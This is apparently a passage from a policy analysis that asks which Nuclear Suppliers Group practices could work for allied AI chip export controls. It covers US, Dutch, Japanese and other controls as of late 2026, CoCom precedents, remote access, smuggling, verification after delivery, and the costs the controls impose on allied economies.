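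Under the Group's 2011 rule, a buyer of enrichment technology should have the Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", apply other safeguards agreed with the IAEA. The July 2026 agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia raises a problem under this rule because it does not require the Protocol. It provides instead for a bilateral safeguards agreement, whose additional measures apply only at declared facilities where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association reports that the July 2026 agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent, a level from which it could quickly reach weapons grade.

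The United States could defend the agreement on two grounds. First, the 2011 rule governs exports, and an agreement that permits future cooperation is not itself an export of enrichment technology. Second, the "pending this" clause allows some sales before a buyer has accepted the Protocol. The second defence is weaker because the clause refers to safeguards agreed with the IAEA, and a bilateral arrangement may not qualify. Safeguards limited to declared facilities also cannot replace the Protocol's access to undeclared sites. The 2011 rule would be tested directly if Washington considered a licence for enrichment technology.

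The no-undercut rule could still matter for ordinary industrial equipment. Suppose Germany refused to license a listed machine tool for a Saudi enrichment plant, and the buyer then ordered an equivalent tool from an American company. The United States should consult Germany before approving the sale.

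## Which of these rules would work for allied AI chip controls

AI chips have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States controls them under its own law, and the Netherlands and Japan control some of the machines that make them. American rules also cover some goods that companies in other allied countries produce.

### Allied controls in December 2026

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and machines for making advanced chips. Officials were to refuse applications by default. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, kept selling China slightly slower models that fell outside the rule, so the government widened the controls in October 2023.

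The United States has since relaxed some of its chip controls, though Congress may tighten them again. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a notice from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a relaxation that took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, if the seller meets conditions that include testing in the United States. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

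The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with remote use. A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them, for example by renting them over the internet from a Malaysian data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs an American licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's computing capacity, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

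The Dutch and Japanese controls cover chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips. After a reported deal with Washington, both governments announced controls in March 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch controls took effect in September.

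In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, surveyed these and other allies in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The survey reports that the United States had extended its own controls to South Korean sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. South Korea might gain an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, restricts its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry, mainly through laws outside its export control system.

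### Proposals for a supplier group

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. Belfield models the agreement on the NPT and refers to the NSG when comparing the chip and nuclear supply chains. The certification requirement resembles the NSG's rule on full-scope safeguards.

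CSIS considers the four older export control groups, including the NSG, too slow and inflexible for AI chips. It describes an informal alternative called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded governments harmonise controls on goods that the older groups have not listed. This keeps the common list but removes the need for Russia's consent. Some experts have also suggested a "Tech Control Alliance" with common lists and shared licensing data, which would work more like the NSG.

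Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the general case for coordination. When governments act alone, buyers tend to use the gaps between their rules to get around the controls.

### Membership without China

China and Russia both take part in the NSG, and its rules apply to buyers according to their safeguards and conduct. Allied chip controls largely target China. A group that included China would need China's consent to a list designed to restrict it.

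CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is a closer precedent for membership than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to control exports to the Soviet bloc, and later to China. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists 17 participants: 15 NATO countries, Japan and Australia. They agreed among themselves which goods to control and which countries to restrict.

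CoCom also reviewed individual exports of its more sensitive goods by consensus, so one objection could stop a sale. NSG participants cannot block one another's exports.

Collective review would prevent undercutting, because no government could approve a sensitive sale alone. It would also have given the Netherlands or Japan a veto over American sales of H200 chips to China. Washington would be unlikely to accept that, and the Dutch have been no keener on outside control. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister said that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a report by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Both governments would give up much less control under a duty to consult like the NSG's.

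A small allied group would still need help from countries that host data centres or handle shipments. CoCom asked non-member countries to control re-exports, allow checks before licensing and after shipment, and cooperate on enforcement. The United States rewarded those that cooperated with easier licensing, but CoCom itself offered them no economic benefit, and some members were reluctant to press them. A chip group could borrow the NSG's practice of letting outside governments adhere to its rules without a vote. This would avoid disputes like the one over India's application to join the NSG. Adherents would want something in return, however, such as easier access to chips.

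### Consensus among a handful of suppliers

Belfield writes that each dual-use good the NSG controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. CSIS identifies the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as the main allied holders of essential technology. A group made up of these governments and the United States would have six members, compared with the NSG's 48.

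Six governments should reach agreement more easily than the NSG does, particularly without the rivalries that have divided it since 2022. But each would have more power to prevent an effective control. If the Dutch government refused to control ASML's most advanced machines, the other five would have no comparable supply of their own to restrict. With a product that 20 companies make in ten countries, governments can still restrict much of the supply when one of them refuses.

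Majority voting would not remove that difficulty. The Netherlands could lose a vote and still license ASML's exports under Dutch law, unless it had first signed a treaty giving up that power. Consensus therefore suits a small group for the same reason it suits the NSG. But participants may then agree only on what the most reluctant supplier will accept. Willing governments could adopt stricter controls first, as eight nuclear suppliers did with full-scope safeguards, but that helps only where they make enough of the product.

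Belfield's figures cover manufacturers, but AI chips also pass through server makers, distributors and data-centre companies. A group could control the supply of new machines through a few factories and still struggle to track chips after they are sold.

### What allied laws permit

The CSIS survey found that all the allies could control listed chips and machines, but their other powers were much narrower than those of the United States.

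| Type of control | United States | Allies, as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Licences for specified chips and machines, including rules for particular countries | Can add goods that the older groups have not listed; none controls advanced chips across all of China, with Taiwan a partial exception |
| Named buyers | The Entity List, which includes Huawei | The EU has no such controls and must use sanctions law; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have limited powers |
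| Uses of unlisted goods | Covers production of advanced chips in China | Covers weapons of mass destruction and military uses; the EU may have wider powers |
| Help from citizens and companies | Covers support for advanced chip production in China | Export control law covers only weapons of mass destruction; South Korea and Taiwan also use other laws |
| Foreign-made goods | Covers many products made with American technology | No meaningful equivalent |

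A common list could start under existing law. To control chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands used a provision of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons, and Japan used a trade law from 1949. More chipmaking equipment was added to the EU's own common list in September 2025.

A control list alone does not stop companies from moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for several chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies relocated production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the controls. A list alone also does not restrict the work of engineers. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chip production in China, while Americans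 could not.

New laws might close these gaps, but governments must also be willing to use them. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the powers they used to impose their controls, so CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain their delay.

### An invented order for AI chips

Suppose a data-centre company in a third country orders 4,000 AI chips from a supplier in Country A, saying it will serve local banks. Officials in Country A learn that the company's main customer will be a Chinese AI developer. They refuse the licence and send the other participants a denial notification.

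The company then uses a subsidiary to order 3,500 chips of a different model, with similar performance, from a supplier in Country B. An NSG-style rule would require Country B to consult Country A if the second export was "essentially identical", but an official comparing model names and quantities might see no match. A chip group would do better to compare the total computing power and the companies that will ultimately use it. Country B could then find the notice, consult Country A and decide for itself using the evidence about the Chinese developer.

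This works only if Country B requires a licence. If its list omits that model, the supplier does not apply for one and no official checks for the notice. The rule also does not cover three other ways the Chinese developer could get the computing power.

- **Smuggling.** A shell company can buy chips in a country where it needs no licence, then ship them on illegally. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023. It warned that new controls would probably move the trade again.
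- **Remote access.** The developer can rent chips that a data centre already owns. Nobody exports anything at that point, so there is no application to refuse. The November rule tries to cover this by regulating chips when suppliers export them and when a data centre changes their use. The CSIS findings suggest that most allies would need new powers to do the same.
- **A change of policy.** Country A can reverse its own refusal, and it need not consult anyone unless another participant has also refused the sale.

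The last gap matters because a government that asks its allies to turn down Chinese customers can later approve sales to similar customers itself, as the United States did with H200 chips in January 2026. A chip group could require participants to notify and consult each other before loosening a common control. It could also have them report the exports they approve. GAO found in 2002 that the NSG did not do this. Companies would object to sharing commercial information, as they do in the nuclear trade, but the reports could give totals by chip type and destination and leave out prices.

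### A list that keeps up with the chips

The NSG took ten years to raise the diameter limit for rotor tubes on one of its lists to match the other. CoCom reviewed its lists over four years, and CSIS estimates that adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. Nvidia needed much less time to adapt its products. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023.

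Allied governments could ask technical experts to review the limits every six months and define them by performance, so that a new model name would not exempt a chip. Frequent changes would make planning harder for companies. A fixed schedule would reduce that problem, but buyers would also know when to stock up.

Delays in enforcing export controls have already let China import more chipmaking machines. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data for June and July 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese governments had announced controls but not yet fully enforced them. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking machines in those two months, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Unlike the NSG, a chip group would need a common starting date for changes to its list, preferably soon after the announcement.

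### Checking chips after delivery

No agency inspects AI chips the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material. An exporter can ask who will use the chips and where, but it might not find out if the chips are later moved or if the data centre that houses them starts serving a new customer.

This makes the Dual-Use List a better comparison than the Trigger List, since Part 2 does not require inspection after delivery either. Governments can therefore run a supplier group without inspectors, as long as they accept that some diversion will go unnoticed.

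Belfield suggests introducing checks in stages, starting with a unique identity for each chip and a register of owners, followed by random audits and security features on the chips. According to Chatham House, the proposed Chip Security Act in the United States would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Location checks could expose some smuggling, but a chip in an approved data centre can still do work for a prohibited customer.

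### Chinese production

Chinese companies also make AI chips, and an allied group would have no control over them. Huawei designs its own, and in 2023 it released a phone with a processor made in China using a fairly advanced 7-nanometre process. If the allies refuse to sell chips, Chinese manufacturers gain customers at home and perhaps abroad.

CoCom faced a similar problem when newly industrialising countries learned to make the goods it controlled. The National Academies wrote that members had to bring those countries into the system or stop controlling goods that outsiders could supply. The first option is hardly available with China, so the group would have to review whether its chip controls still blocked access to anything.

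The case for controlling chipmaking machines is stronger, because China needs foreign machines to make advanced chips in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment warned that Chinese chipmakers could quickly catch up with foreign competitors if Japan and the Netherlands withdrew their controls. An allied group might therefore keep strict limits on machines for longer than on any particular chip.

### Who bears the cost

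Park, a researcher at MIT, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Park points out that many Japanese equipment makers rely heavily on Chinese customers, and that Japanese policymakers worried Beijing would retaliate. Park adds that disagreements in Washington over selling Nvidia chips to China made it harder to keep allies committed.

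The NSG offers no model for compensating for lost sales. Its members have refused exports mainly to a few countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, whereas China is a major market for allied chip equipment. Direct payments would be hard to calculate because companies could exaggerate their lost sales and might have lost some of them to Chinese competitors anyway.

Access to other markets is a possible substitute. *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), published by the American technology policy institute ITIF, argues that joining the controls would expand South Korea's access to allied markets and gradually offset lost exports to China. A gradual offset would do little at first for a company that loses a large customer this year. Guaranteed purchases or temporary support could cover the gap, but the United States would have to offer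 them before allies agreed to the controls, when those allies had the most reason to refuse.

### Using American law instead

The United States could avoid much of this bargaining by relying on its foreign direct product rule, which needs no consensus and applies American controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. The December 2024 version covers some foreign chipmaking machines that contain any chip of American origin. CSIS concludes that this includes effectively every chip in the world, because chips made with American machines count as American in origin. Companies cannot escape the rule just by moving production to another country.

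The proposed MATCH Act would push allies further. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the act would target immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than ASML's most advanced models, and support for machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch position. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Chinese outlets have an interest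 in presenting the allies as divided, but the officials made these objections in public.

Supporters of American pressure can reply that voluntary coordination was slow and left gaps, and that a deadline gives allies a reason to act. But Washington depends on allied officials to investigate companies, share intelligence and stop shipments. The Carnegie Endowment warned that governments under too much pressure could delay cooperation or even roll back existing controls.

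American law might work better as a fallback for a supplier group. Countries that adopted and enforced the common list would be exempt from American rules, much as Washington has suggested for South Korea, while the rules would still apply to goods from other countries. Allies would trust this arrangement only if the participants decided together what counted as equivalent enforcement. If Washington decided alone, it could withdraw an exemption whenever its policy changed.
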